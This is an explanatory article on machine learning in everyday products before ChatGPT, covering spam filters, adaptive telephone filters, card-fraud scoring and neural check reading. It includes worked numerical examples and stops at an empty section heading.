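# Neural networks and statistical learning in everyday products before ChatGPT

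## What a learned system is and how it becomes part of a product

Machine learning means building programs from examples instead of writing all their rules by hand. A learned system is a program built this way, and its behavior comes mainly from adjustable numbers fitted to data. From the 1960s onward, telephone companies, banks, post offices and later internet firms used learned systems in ordinary services to read handwriting, score card payments, transcribe speech, translate text, sort photographs and filter spam. Some were neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units, but many used other statistical methods. These uses all began before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

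In October 2015, an American with an Android phone could deposit a paper check by photographing it and sending the picture to her bank. Many banks licensed the software for this from Mitek Systems, a San Diego company. Mitek's *Form 10-K* for the year to September 2015 lists agreements with 4,495 financial institutions, including the ten largest US retail banks. The software straightened the image and read the amount in both figures and words. Mitek called this character recognition, a term that covers both neural and non-neural methods.

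Her email has meanwhile passed through Gmail's spam filter. Google's *Official Gmail Blog* (2015) announced that the filter, which had used machine learning since the service began, now had a neural network to catch the spam that could pass for wanted mail. At lunch she dictates a message. Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015) had reported in *Google voice search* a few weeks earlier that a new neural network identified the sounds of speech for dictation on Android phones. In the evening she reads a Spanish newspaper through Google Translate, which was also a learned system but not yet a neural one. Le and Schuster (2016) explained in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that Google had launched the service ten years earlier with a method that broke sentences into words and phrases and translated these largely independently. Conventional code did the rest of the day's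 work, such as crediting the account and delivering the mail.

### Rules and examples

A programmer who wants to stop spam by hand writes rules, such as moving any message with "prize" in the subject line to the spam folder. Spammers then write "pr1ze", and the rule catches a school's letter about its prize-giving, so the programmer has to add more rules and exceptions. Rules for language in general are even harder to write. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, recalls two sentences from a student course, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". They look alike, but to see that their grammar differs, a reader needs to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Haigh notes that attempts to write down such background knowledge systematically have failed.

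Engineers can build a spam filter by collecting messages that people have already sorted and running a procedure that finds numbers that reproduce the sorting, instead of writing the rules by hand. Gmail's users supply the examples each time they click "Report spam" or "Not spam". The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) similarly contrasts training a neural network for a task with giving it a fixed set of instructions.

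A feature is a measured property of the input, such as how often a word occurs in an email. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature raises or lowers the system's score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores come close to the right answers for a set of examples. A threshold is the score above which the system acts.

### One unit, with numbers

A neural network is built from units that each multiply their inputs by weights and add up the products. In 1943 the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed an on-or-off version of this unit as a model of neurons in the brain. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) uses a smooth version, which is easy to work through by hand.

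Take an invented spam filter with two features. The first input is the number of times "prize" appears in the message. The second is 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book and 0 otherwise. Let the weights be 1.2 and −2.0, and let the bias, a constant added to every sum, be −0.6. A message arrives from a friend's address and mentions a prize twice:

z = (1.2 × 2) + (−2.0 × 1) − 0.6 = −0.2

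output = 1/(1 + e^−z) = 1/(1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.45

The second formula converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives one half, so with a bias of −0.6 the output exceeds one half only when the weighted inputs total more than 0.6. This is why Rumelhart and colleagues described a bias as equivalent to a threshold of the opposite sign. If the filter's cutoff is 0.5, this message stays in the inbox.

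Now suppose the message was spam after all, because somebody had hijacked the friend's account. The right answer was 1. Training measures the error as half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, and asks how the error would change if each weight rose a little. For a single unit the answer is a product of three numbers:

- the output minus the right answer, 0.45 − 1 = −0.55
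- the steepness of the squeezing curve at that point, 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.25
- the input that the weight multiplies, which is 2 for "prize", 1 for the address book and 1 for the bias

The first two multiply to about −0.14, so raising both weights and the bias would reduce the error. The "prize" weight should move twice as far as the other two numbers. With a step size of 1, the weights become 1.47 and −1.86, and the bias becomes −0.46. The same message now gives a sum of 0.62 and an output of 0.65, which is enough to send it to the spam folder.

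The step also slightly raises the score of legitimate mail from friends, because an address-book entry now counts for less. Adjustments from other examples have to offset this. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), most practitioners average the adjustment over a small batch of examples and repeat this with many batches until the error stops falling. They then measure performance on a separate test set, because a system that does well on its training examples may still fail on new ones.

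### Several layers

A single unit can only add up weighted evidence for and against, so it cannot represent some simple patterns. Suppose a unit should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so the bias b cannot be positive. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Subtracting b, which is zero or negative, cannot make that sum smaller, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1, whatever its weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publicized such limits in a 1969 book about the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, which had only one layer of adjustable weights.

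The remedy is to put hidden units between input and output. The examples give right answers only for the output units, so training needs another way to work out how to change the hidden units' weights. Backpropagation provides one. The network first computes its outputs layer by layer. For each output unit, the procedure then calculates, as above, how a change in the unit's sum would alter the error. It multiplies that figure by the weight on each incoming connection and passes the result back to the hidden unit at the other end. It adds up the results passed back to each hidden unit and uses the total in place of "output minus right answer" in the three-part product. The same arithmetic then gives the changes for the hidden unit's own weights, and the procedure can repeat for as many layers as there are.

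Rumelhart and colleagues tried this on a row of six on-or-off inputs, where the network had to detect whether the left half mirrored the right. No single input shows whether the row is symmetrical. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns, a network with two hidden units had learned a solution that nobody had programmed. Each hidden unit gave mirrored positions equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero and left both hidden units off, which let the output come on. Any asymmetrical pattern left a remainder that switched on one hidden unit, and that unit suppressed the output.

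The Nobel Committee for Physics credits earlier work by others and says the three reinvented the scheme. They did not take the word "neural" literally, and wrote that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

### Neural networks and other statistical models

Statisticians call a model like the single unit worked through above logistic regression. Ellis (2024), in lecture notes from Queen's University, points out that neural networks and logistic regression share the formula. A spam filter made of one such unit is a statistical model, and there is no need to call it neural. Neural networks are distinguished by their layers, and above all by the hidden units that form their own features.

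This matters most for raw data such as pictures. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose may be nearly identical, so a weighted sum of pixels cannot sort the photographs correctly. Either an expert designs better features by hand, or a network with several layers learns them, typically starting with edges and building up to parts of objects.

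For a long time, experts usually designed the features that a learned system used. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that many practical applications of machine learning still applied a weighted sum and a threshold to hand-designed features. They gave no count, but all three were leading advocates of neural networks and had little reason to understate how widely they were used. They also recalled that most machine-learning researchers had largely abandoned neural networks in the late 1990s. Haigh similarly writes in Communications of the ACM that neural networks did not at first drive AI research's turn to probability. Much of what people now remember as early AI in products was therefore not neural. Naive Bayes, a common method in spam filters, uses counts of words in past mail. Language models, which estimate how likely a sequence of words is, were long based on counts of short phrases.

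One product could also mix the two kinds. Sak and colleagues describe a traditional speech recognizer as a chain. It cuts the sound into slices of 10 milliseconds, and an acoustic model estimates which speech sound each slice contains. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a sequence of hidden states from noisy observations, imposes an order on those estimates. A pronunciation model links sounds to words, and a language model favors likely sentences. For some 30 years the standard acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes each sound by a blend of bell curves and is not a neural network. Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, announced Google's move to neural networks with the Jelly Bean release of Android, but only the acoustic model changed. Google's voicemail transcription switched later. In *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*,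 Beaufays (2015) reported that the service had replaced the Gaussian mixtures it had used since its launch in 2009. So in the same year, a company could use neural networks in one service but not another, or in only some parts of a single service.

A system that did well in research was not always ready for a product. The researcher Kyunghyun Cho recalled in Communications of the ACM that academic neural systems matched Google's at a 2015 translation workshop. Google kept its older system for another year because, according to Le and Schuster, neural translation was not yet fast or accurate enough for a public service.

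### Thresholds, false positives and doubtful cases

A trained model produces a score, and someone has to decide what the product does with that score. Suppose a company runs a filter on 1,000 messages sent to its public address, of which 400 are spam and 600 are wanted. A false positive is a wanted message that the filter flags as spam.

| Rule | Spam missed | False positives | Sent to a person |
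|---|---|---|---|
| Flag above 0.2 | 6 | 67 | 0 |
| Flag above 0.5 | 21 | 17 | 0 |
| Flag above 0.9 | 84 | 3 | 0 |
| Flag above 0.9, accept below 0.2, refer the rest | 6 | 3 | 142 |

The model is the same in every row. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest total mistakes, 38, but the company may well prefer 0.9. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 14 wanted messages and lets through 63 more pieces of spam, which is worthwhile if losing a customer's letter is more than four and a half times as bad as having to delete an advertisement. Training cannot determine how much worse one mistake is than the other.

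The last row adds a reject option, which lets the software pass doubtful cases to an employee. The software's own mistakes fall to nine, but it rejects 14.2 percent of cases. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the employee's time and how often the employee is wrong. A bank can have a clerk check the doubtful cases, but a free email service cannot have staff read its users' doubtful mail, so it has to pick a threshold and accept the resulting errors.

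When bad cases are rare, a larger share of the cases a system flags are false positives. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.5 and the error rates stay the same, but only 10 cases in 1,000 are bad, as might happen with fraud. The system catches nine or ten of them and wrongly flags about 28 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly three in four flagged cases are harmless.

Published error rates need the same care. In 2015 Google reported that spam made up less than 0.1 percent of the average Gmail inbox, and that under 0.05 percent of wanted mail landed in the spam folder. The second figure is a false positive rate. The first is the share of inbox mail that is spam, so working out what share of spam the filter caught would also require knowing how much spam arrived.

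### Timeline

The research milestones below come from the Nobel Committee and from LeCun and colleagues. The information on IBM, the check readers, Dragon and Siri comes from Haigh's column, and the remaining product dates up to 2016 come from Google's announcements.

| Date | Event | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Frank Rosenblatt proposes the perceptron | Neural |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert publish its limits; funding for neural networks dries up | Neural |
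| 1984 | IBM can transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, taking a night per sentence | Statistical, not neural |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams show what backpropagation can do with hidden units | Neural |
| 1996 | NCR builds digit recognition from Bell Labs into commercial check readers | Neural |
| Late 1990s | Dragon NaturallySpeaking transcribes continuous speech on home computers | Statistical, not neural |
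| 2006 | Google launches Translate with phrase-based translation | Statistical, not neural |
| 2011 | Apple builds the Siri assistant into iPhones | Statistical, not neural, for speech recognition |
| 2012 | Google moves speech recognition on Android to neural networks; a neural network nearly halves the best rival error rates in the ImageNet photograph contest | Neural |
| 2015 | Google adds a neural network to Gmail's spam filter | Neural, alongside older methods |
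| 2016 | Google Translate switches to a neural network, starting with Chinese to English | Neural |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Neural |

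## Early commercial uses in telephone lines and card payments

Telephone companies were among the first businesses to depend on learned systems. In 1959, Stanford electrical engineer Bernard Widrow and his first graduate student, Ted Hoff, devised the rule that set the weights in these systems. Stanford Magazine's obituary of Widrow, *Trailblazer of Computers That Learn*, lists telephone modems among the technologies based on his work.

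### The least-mean-squares rule

In *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, Widrow and Hoff (1960) described a machine about the size of a lunch pail, which they named Adaline, for "adaptive linear". An operator set crude shapes of the letters T, G and F on a square of sixteen toggle switches, each of which counted as +1 or −1. A meter showed the weighted sum of these inputs, plus a bias. If the reading was off, the operator adjusted the sixteen weights and the bias by hand, changing each by the same amount in the direction that reduced the error, so that each change removed one seventeenth of it. The operator then moved to the next letter. Correcting one letter partly upset the others, so the operator kept going through them until the errors stayed small.

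Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, give the rule in a general form:

new weight = old weight + α × error × input ÷ (sum of the squares of all inputs)

The error is the right answer minus the weighted sum, and α is the fraction of that error that one step removes, in practice between 0.1 and 1. Adaline used an α of 1. Each of its seventeen inputs is +1 or −1, so their squares add up to 17, which is where the seventeenths come from. The rule resembles the training step for a single unit in the spam example, but it measures the error on the plain sum, so the steepness of the squeezing curve doesn't affect the step. Over many examples, small steps move the weights toward the values with the smallest average squared error, which is why the rule is called least mean squares.

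### Echoes and smeared pulses

An adaptive filter applies this rule to a signal that changes over time. Its inputs are the signal's latest sample and some earlier ones. Widrow and Winter explain how such filters work on telephone lines in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*.

A long-distance call uses a separate circuit for each direction because its amplifiers work only one way. At each end, a transformer is meant to keep the incoming voice out of the outgoing circuit. Engineers balance it for an average local line, so on a real line some of the incoming voice leaks through, and the distant caller hears an echo. Older equipment prevented the echo by letting only the person who spoke first be heard. An adaptive echo canceler lets both people talk at once. It learns to predict the leak from the incoming voice and subtracts it from the outgoing signal.

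In this invented example, a telephone line returns 20 percent of the incoming signal one sample late, and the person at the near end is silent. The filter has one weight for the current sample and another for the previous sample. Both weights start at zero, and α is 0.5. The incoming samples are 2, 1 and −2.

| Inputs (current, previous) | Actual echo | Predicted echo | Error | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
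| 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04, 0.08 |
| −2, 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0, 0.10 |

After two steps the first weight is back at zero, where it belongs, and the second is halfway to the correct 0.20.

The filter might seem likely to cancel the near speaker's voice as well, since it tries to make the outgoing signal as small as possible. Widrow and Winter's analysis of noise canceling shows why it does not. Call the near speaker's voice s, the leaked echo n and the filter's prediction y. The outgoing signal is then s + n − y, and its average power is

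average of (s + n − y)² = average of s² + average of (n − y)²

The remaining term, 2s(n − y), averages to zero because the two people's voices are unrelated. The filter cannot change s², so it can reduce the total only by bringing y closer to the echo.

Modems send computer data over telephone lines as pulses. The line smears each pulse into its neighbors, and at high speed the receiver can no longer tell them apart. An adaptive equalizer is a filter that learns to undo the smearing. Training it requires the original pulses, which the receiving modem doesn't have. Robert Lucky of Bell Labs solved this in the 1960s by rounding each of the filter's outputs to the nearest permitted value and treating the result as the right answer. Most of these guesses are correct even before training, so the filter's weights improve on average, and better weights give better guesses. According to Widrow and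 Winter, an equalizer let a modem send about four times as much data over the same line with the same reliability, and by 1988 every high-speed modem had one.

### Whether a single unit is a neural network

In a 1988 study of neural networks, the US defense research agency DARPA put the equalizer first among commercial applications and described it as a network with a single neuron, according to the software manual *Neural Network Toolbox* (2005). Widrow and Winter likewise write that the equalizer's weighted sum and rounding step together make one Adaline, and the arithmetic is the same.

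Yet their article also treats adaptive filters and neural networks as separate fields, and reports that neural networks had not yet had as much commercial impact as the filters. The history also supports treating them as separate. Widrow and Lehr recall that Widrow's group turned to adaptive filtering after it failed to train networks with several adjustable layers, and returned to neural networks about twenty years later.

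These filters also lack hidden units, and the echo canceler has no threshold. Its output is a weighted sum, which amounts to linear regression refitted with every sample. It is therefore more accurate to call the filters learned systems that share an ancestor with neural networks. Neural networks were in commercial use by the 1960s if these filters count, but only from the 1980s if they do not.

### Baggage screening and the 1994 survey

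In *Neural networks* (1994), Widrow, Rumelhart and Lehr surveyed applications in industry, business and science for *Communications of the ACM*. They listed airport baggage screening among the systems in use and wrote that companies kept the details of most such systems secret.

The baggage scanner came from the US contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). It directed neutrons at a suitcase and looked for the pattern that explosives produce. According to Russell's *Neural Networks*, SAIC first classified the readings with linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method based on a weighted sum. This was slow because staff had to group the luggage by size and set the machine for each group. With a deadline approaching on its Federal Aviation Administration contract, SAIC switched to a neural network. Shea, who worked for SAIC, and Lin compared the two methods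 in *Detection of explosives in checked airline baggage using an artificial neural system* (1989), using data from field tests of a prototype. The network did better "over a substantial range", though not necessarily in all cases.

Such successes were still scattered. In May 1994, 93 researchers, officials and company engineers discussed practical uses at a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory workshop. According to Kemeny and Thakoor (1994), in *A Decade of Neural Networks*, participants could cite Papnet, a commercial product that screened Pap smears for cancer, and character recognition that AT&T was developing for the US Postal Service. But they concluded that neural networks had not yet become routine, and that the field might fade again without a broad market.

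### How a card payment gets its score

US fraud losses on MasterCard and Visa cards reached $500 million in 1991, up 40 percent, according to American Banker's *First USA's card fraud weapon a neural network*. Banks looked for fraud with simple rules. Mellon Bank, for example, flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, though a family on vacation might also make that many.

HNC, a San Diego company that started in 1986 with government contracts, sold a neural network called Falcon to detect card fraud. Its chief executive said the technology was first used to find tanks hidden among boulders and trees. HNC applied for a patent in September 1992, and *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, 1998) describes the design in detail.

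Suppose a woman in Ohio uses her card mostly for groceries and gas, and one night somebody uses it to buy two stereos in Nevada. The shop's terminal sends the amount, the time, the type of shop and its ZIP code. The software looks up the card's transactions from the past seven days and a profile of averages from the past six months. It uses all this data to calculate features such as the number of out-of-state purchases, the average time between purchases and the share of the day's spending at each type of shop.

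A network with hidden units turns the features into a fraud score. A large purchase or a purchase in a distant state may be harmless on its own, but the hidden units can raise the score when the two occur together. The older rules compared one variable at a time with a fixed limit, so they could miss such combinations. HNC trained the network by backpropagation on past transactions, with about ten legitimate accounts for every fraudulent one. A penalty on unnecessary weights kept the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

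When a score exceeds the threshold, the bank's response depends on how fast its computers are. The slowest systems score the day's transactions overnight and block the account the next day, after the thief has bought both stereos. Faster systems score each payment just after approval, in time to stop the second purchase. The fastest score it before approval and can stop the first.

A fraud analyst at the bank then sees the score, the recent transactions, the customer's telephone number and the best time to call. The screen also shows reason codes, which are short explanations of what raised the score. According to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, Falcon sorts the values of each feature into ranges during training and records the scores that usually occur with each range. When a new payment scores high, Falcon reports the features whose values usually occur with similar scores as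 the reasons.

These codes are estimates of what drove the score, and another method can give different ones. FICO compared its codes with those of LIME, a newer technique that changes the inputs slightly and measures how the score changes. All three top reasons matched in only 11 percent of the high-scoring cases, and two of the three matched in 53 percent. FICO's experts preferred their own company's explanations. In one case, LIME listed declined PINs as a reason when there had been none.

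The patent by Gopinathan and colleagues covers any predictive model, and describes neural networks as essentially a statistical technique. FICO, which later bought HNC, says Falcon was a neural network from its launch in 1992. But in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics*, Horan (2014), who ran FICO's fraud business, dates the card profiles to 1992 and the neural models to 1993. Citigroup also put a neural network for detecting card fraud into service in 1992, according to *Building neural networks*.

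### Pooled data and the results at Mellon

A single bank sees few frauds of any one kind, so it has few examples for training a model. Siegel (2024) recounts that a small group of banks agreed to combine their records under HNC's lead. By late 1993, Falcon was monitoring nearly 25 million accounts for nine clients, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. It scored each account with two models, one built from all clients' fraud data and the other based on the cardholder's own habits. Card issuers still score payments this way in 2026. In 2024, Siegel put Falcon's coverage at 2.6 billion cards, about two-thirds of the world's total.

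The examples also need labels, and cardholders supply most of them by disputing charges they did not make. Siegel points out that people are less likely to dispute small charges, so small frauds are underrepresented in the data. If the software blocks a payment and nobody complains, the payment may be labeled as fraud in the next round of training, even though the only evidence is the earlier model's score. Customers correct some of these mistakes by complaining.

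Mellon Bank bought a rival system from Nestor, a Rhode Island company. American Banker reported what had changed after seven months. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows, using a seven-day week.

| | Old rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged per day | up to 1,000 | about 400 |
| Calls to customers per day | about 150 | about 120 |
| Frauds found | 1 a week | 4 a day |
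| Calls per fraud found | about 1,050 | about 30 |

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that fraud increased or that the investigators got better. Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly of Nestor published a more careful test in 1994. They trained a network on labeled transactions from a card issuer, including cases of stolen, counterfeit and undelivered cards, and tested it on all account activity in the following two months. It found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the rules did, with about a twentieth of the false positives. Testing on later data was a sound choice, because a fraud detector has to catch future fraud. But Nestor was testing its own product, and it compared the network with a set of crude rules, so a simpler statistical model might have done nearly as well.

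### Why most alarms are false

Even with the new system, about 29 of every 30 calls from Mellon went to customers whose cards were fine. This does not mean that the network was bad. Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp, in *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, put fraud at about one transaction in a thousand. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of frauds and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest payments. Out of a million payments:

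| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Of the 10,790 flagged payments, 7.4 percent are fraudulent, so there are more than twelve false alarms for every real one. To make half the alarms real, the bank would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.08 percent without missing any more fraud.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that never flags anything is right 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.0 percent for the model in the table. Brause and colleagues set 99.9 percent as the lowest acceptable success rate, which this program reaches without catching any fraud.

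If a network is trained on a sample with extra fraud, a score of 500 out of 1,000 need not mean an even chance of fraud. Suppose the network learns from one fraud for every ten honest payments and accurately estimates the probability of fraud in that mixture. When it outputs one half, the payment's details are ten times as likely to appear in a fraud as in an honest payment. Among real payments, where honest ones outnumber frauds by 999 to one, the same details imply a probability of only about 1 percent.

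A bank can save money even when many of its fraud alarms are false. At a hypothetical $3 per call and $200 saved per fraud caught, the 10,790 calls would cost the bank about $32,000 and save it $160,000. This calculation leaves out the inconvenience to a customer whose card is declined at a restaurant.

### The fall in fraud losses

According to FICO's *Infographic*, losses on US credit card transactions fell from 18 cents per $100 in 1992 to 5.2 cents in 2012. FICO sells Falcon, and its comparison starts in the year Falcon went on sale.

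FICO itself says that many factors contributed, including security features on the cards and customers taking better care of their passwords and PINs. The statisticians Bolton and Hand call such measures fraud prevention, as opposed to detection, which begins once prevention has failed. Horan recalls that shop clerks used to telephone for approval and thieves stole the carbon copies of receipts. Electronic terminals made both practices largely obsolete. The starting year also matters, because losses had just jumped by 40 percent and might have fallen without any new software.

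The figure is also a rate, so it can fall while losses grow. American Banker cited an estimate of at least $967 million in US losses for 1993, and Siegel puts annual losses in the early 2020s at around $10 billion. The two estimates may not cover the same kinds of cards, and neither allows for inflation, but spending on cards clearly grew much faster than fraud. Some of the growth in spending may have come from purchases that carried little risk of fraud anyway.

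Siegel nevertheless credits Falcon with the whole reduction of more than 70 percent, and calculates that it saves the United States about $20 billion a year. Siegel also writes that almost 1 percent of card transactions were fraudulent in 1992. That fits FICO's 0.18 percent of spending only if the average fraudulent purchase was less than a fifth the size of an ordinary one, which seems unlikely. Results from individual banks, such as Mellon's, are better evidence that the scoring helped. Colonial National Bank also told American Banker that Falcon had cut its losses from counterfeit and undelivered cards by as much as half. Neither bank's results show how much of the national decline was due to scoring.

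## Reading handwritten checks and postal addresses

Falcon worked on data that shops and banks already held as numbers, but check amounts and postal addresses were written on paper, and in 1990 people still did most of the work of reading them. Gupta, Riordan and Roman (1990), in *Integration of Traditional Imaging, Expert Systems, and Neural Network Techniques*, explained that machines could read a check's account number, which is printed in a special typeface, but that an operator had to read the amount and type it in. The United States processed about 50 billion checks a year. Rules were little help because people write amounts in so many different ways.

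The best-known attempt to automate this reading came from AT&T's Bell Labs in New Jersey, where Yann LeCun and others developed the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across a whole image. Convolutional networks became the dominant method for recognizing photographs after 2012, but one of their first commercial uses was reading checks.

### One filter for the whole image

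An ordinary neural network connects every input to every hidden unit. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes two drawbacks of doing this with images. First, even a small image has several hundred pixels, so a layer of 100 hidden units needs tens of thousands of weights and a large set of examples to train them. Second, the weights that detect a corner in one place fail to detect it two pixels lower, so the network has to learn the same detector again for each position.

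In a convolutional network, each hidden unit takes its input from a small patch of the image, and all the units in a group share one set of weights. This is equivalent to sliding a single filter across the image and recording its output at every position. For example, a filter might have the weights −1, 2 and −1 and move along a row of pixels, where 1 is ink and 0 is paper. It multiplies three neighboring pixels by these weights, adds up the products, moves one pixel to the right and repeats. Its output is highest when a thin stroke lies under the middle weight.

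| Row of pixels | Filter outputs | Averages of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0, 0, −1, 2, −1, 0 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 |

In the second row the stroke is one pixel further right, and the filter's outputs have moved with it. The last column shows subsampling, which averages neighboring outputs and blurs their exact position. Here the highest average stays in the same place despite the shift. Exact positions vary from writer to writer anyway. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a 7, which can be identified from the rough arrangement of the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down.

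LeNet-5, the 1998 version of the network, takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Its first layer slides six filters of 5 by 5 pixels across the image. Each filter has 25 weights and a bias, so the layer's 122,304 connections share only 156 adjustable numbers. The second layer averages blocks of four outputs. A third layer combines the simple features into larger ones, and a fourth averages again. Two more layers reduce the result to 84 numbers, which the output layer compares with a stylized 7-by-12 picture of each character. The designers drew these pictures by hand and gave similar ones to characters that people confuse, such as the letter O and zero. An ambiguous shape then scores well as either character, and a later step can use the context to choose between them.

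Backpropagation sets the filters' weights in the usual way, except that the program adds up the adjustments for all connections that share a weight.

### Error rates on postal digits

The Bell Labs group first trained its networks on digits from handwritten ZIP codes supplied by the US Postal Service. Law (2023), in *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, reports that a 1988 network misread 6 percent of the digits, LeCun's first version of LeNet misread 5 percent in 1989, and a revised version misread 3.4 percent in 1990. The group put the human error rate at 2.5 percent.

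These rates are for single digits, and a basic ZIP code has five. If the errors were independent, a 3.4 percent error rate would leave only 84 percent of codes entirely correct. The real share would probably be somewhat higher, because poor handwriting tends to affect several digits of the same code. Rejecting doubtful digits reduces errors but leaves some codes incomplete. According to Gupta and colleagues, AT&T's network had a 1 percent error rate when it rejected 9 percent of the samples. If errors and rejections were independent from digit to digit, about 95 percent of the codes it read in full would be correct, but 38 percent of all codes would contain at least one rejected digit.

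The 1998 results do not continue this series, because LeCun and colleagues used a different set of digits, which Census Bureau employees and high-school students had written. They did compare many methods on the same 10,000 test images:

| Method | Neural network? | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of pixels for each digit | Single layer only | 12% |
| Closest match among the training images | No | 5.0% |
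| Ordinary network with 300 hidden units | Yes | 4.7% |
| LeNet-1, a small convolutional network | Yes | 1.7% |
| LeNet-5 | Yes | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies added to the training images | Yes | 0.8% |
| Modified support vector machine | No | 0.8% |

A support vector machine is a statistical method that finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes. It was as accurate here as the neural network LeNet-5, but the standard version needed about 14 million multiplications per digit, while LeNet-5 has only about 345,000 connections. That difference mattered to banks because they had to process a day's checks.

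### From a picture of a check to an amount

LeNet-5 is designed to read one character in the middle of an image, but a check has many characters, some of which touch. The group therefore built a larger system around the network. The system keeps several possible readings and gives each a penalty, a number that rises as the reading becomes less plausible.

Check-reading software first looks for areas that might contain the amount and gives each a penalty based on its position, size and shape. Finding the amount is easy on a personal check, but business checks have no standard layout, so the software can mistake the date, the check number or a "not to exceed" limit for the amount.

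The software then cuts each area into pieces of ink. One method drops lines from the top of the area. A line that meets ink slides along its edge, and if it gets stuck in a dip, it cuts straight down. This can separate two touching zeros, but some cuts go through the middle of a character. The customer's 4 is also in two pieces already. The software therefore tries each piece alone and joined to its neighbors.

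LeNet-5 scores every candidate against 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" class for pieces that are not characters at all. A grammar, which is a description of every valid way to write an amount, then removes the impossible strings. With invented penalties, four of the readings might look like this:

| Reading | Treatment of the 4 | Total penalty | Valid amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L17.50 | Two characters | 0.9 | No |
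| 47.50 | One character | 1.0 | Yes |
| 41.50 | One character | 2.7 | Yes |
| 617.50 | Two characters | 3.6 | Yes |

The first reading has the lowest penalty, but an amount can't contain an L, so the software picks 47.50, the valid reading with the lowest penalty. In practice there are too many combinations to list, so it uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the path with the lowest total penalty through a chain of choices.

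The software still has to decide whether to trust the answer. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, a shorter paper from 1997, convert the penalties into a probability. If the three valid readings in the table are the only ones, this gives

confidence = e^(−1.0) ÷ (e^(−1.0) + e^(−2.7) + e^(−3.6)) ≈ 0.80

With a threshold of 0.9, the software rejects the check and an operator types the amount. If the customer had put a bar through the 7, ruling out 41.50, the confidence would have been 0.93 and the software would have accepted the check.

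LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on 500,000 images of characters, and then on pieces of real checks that people had labeled. Next they trained part of the whole system jointly, using only the correct amount of each check as the label. They present this joint training as a central idea of their paper, but concede that it made only a minor difference to the check results because it adjusted few of the system's parameters. They credit the improvement mainly to a larger network with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a design that made the manually programmed parts easy to tune. In the finished check reader, a neural network recognized the characters, while programmers had written the rules for finding the amount and dividing it into pieces.

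### What remained for the operators

For a bank, a check reader was worth buying if it read 50 percent of checks correctly, misread no more than 1 percent, and sent the other 49 percent to operators. Le Cun and colleagues reported exactly this result on a natural mixture of business and personal checks.

The better-known test used 646 business checks that the software had classed as machine-printed. It read 82 percent correctly, rejected 17 percent and got 1 percent wrong. The previous system had read 68 percent of the same checks correctly and rejected 31 percent, with the same error rate. For every 1,000 checks, that means:

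| | Read correctly | Read wrongly | Left to operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's threshold | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| Printed business checks, previous system | 680 | 10 | 310 |
| Printed business checks, new system | 820 | 10 | 170 |

With the new system, operators had to type 45 percent fewer amounts from printed business checks than with the old one. They probably saved less than 45 percent of their typing time, since the rejected checks are the hardest to read. From the mixture of checks that included handwritten personal ones, operators still had to type almost half the amounts.

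No operator looks at the ten wrong amounts, because the software has accepted them. They make up 1.2 percent of the 830 printed checks that the new system accepts, and 2 percent of the 510 accepted at the bank's threshold. The test was too small to measure the error rate well. One percent of 646 is six or seven checks, and another sample of the same size could easily have contained three errors or a dozen.

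### How many US checks it read

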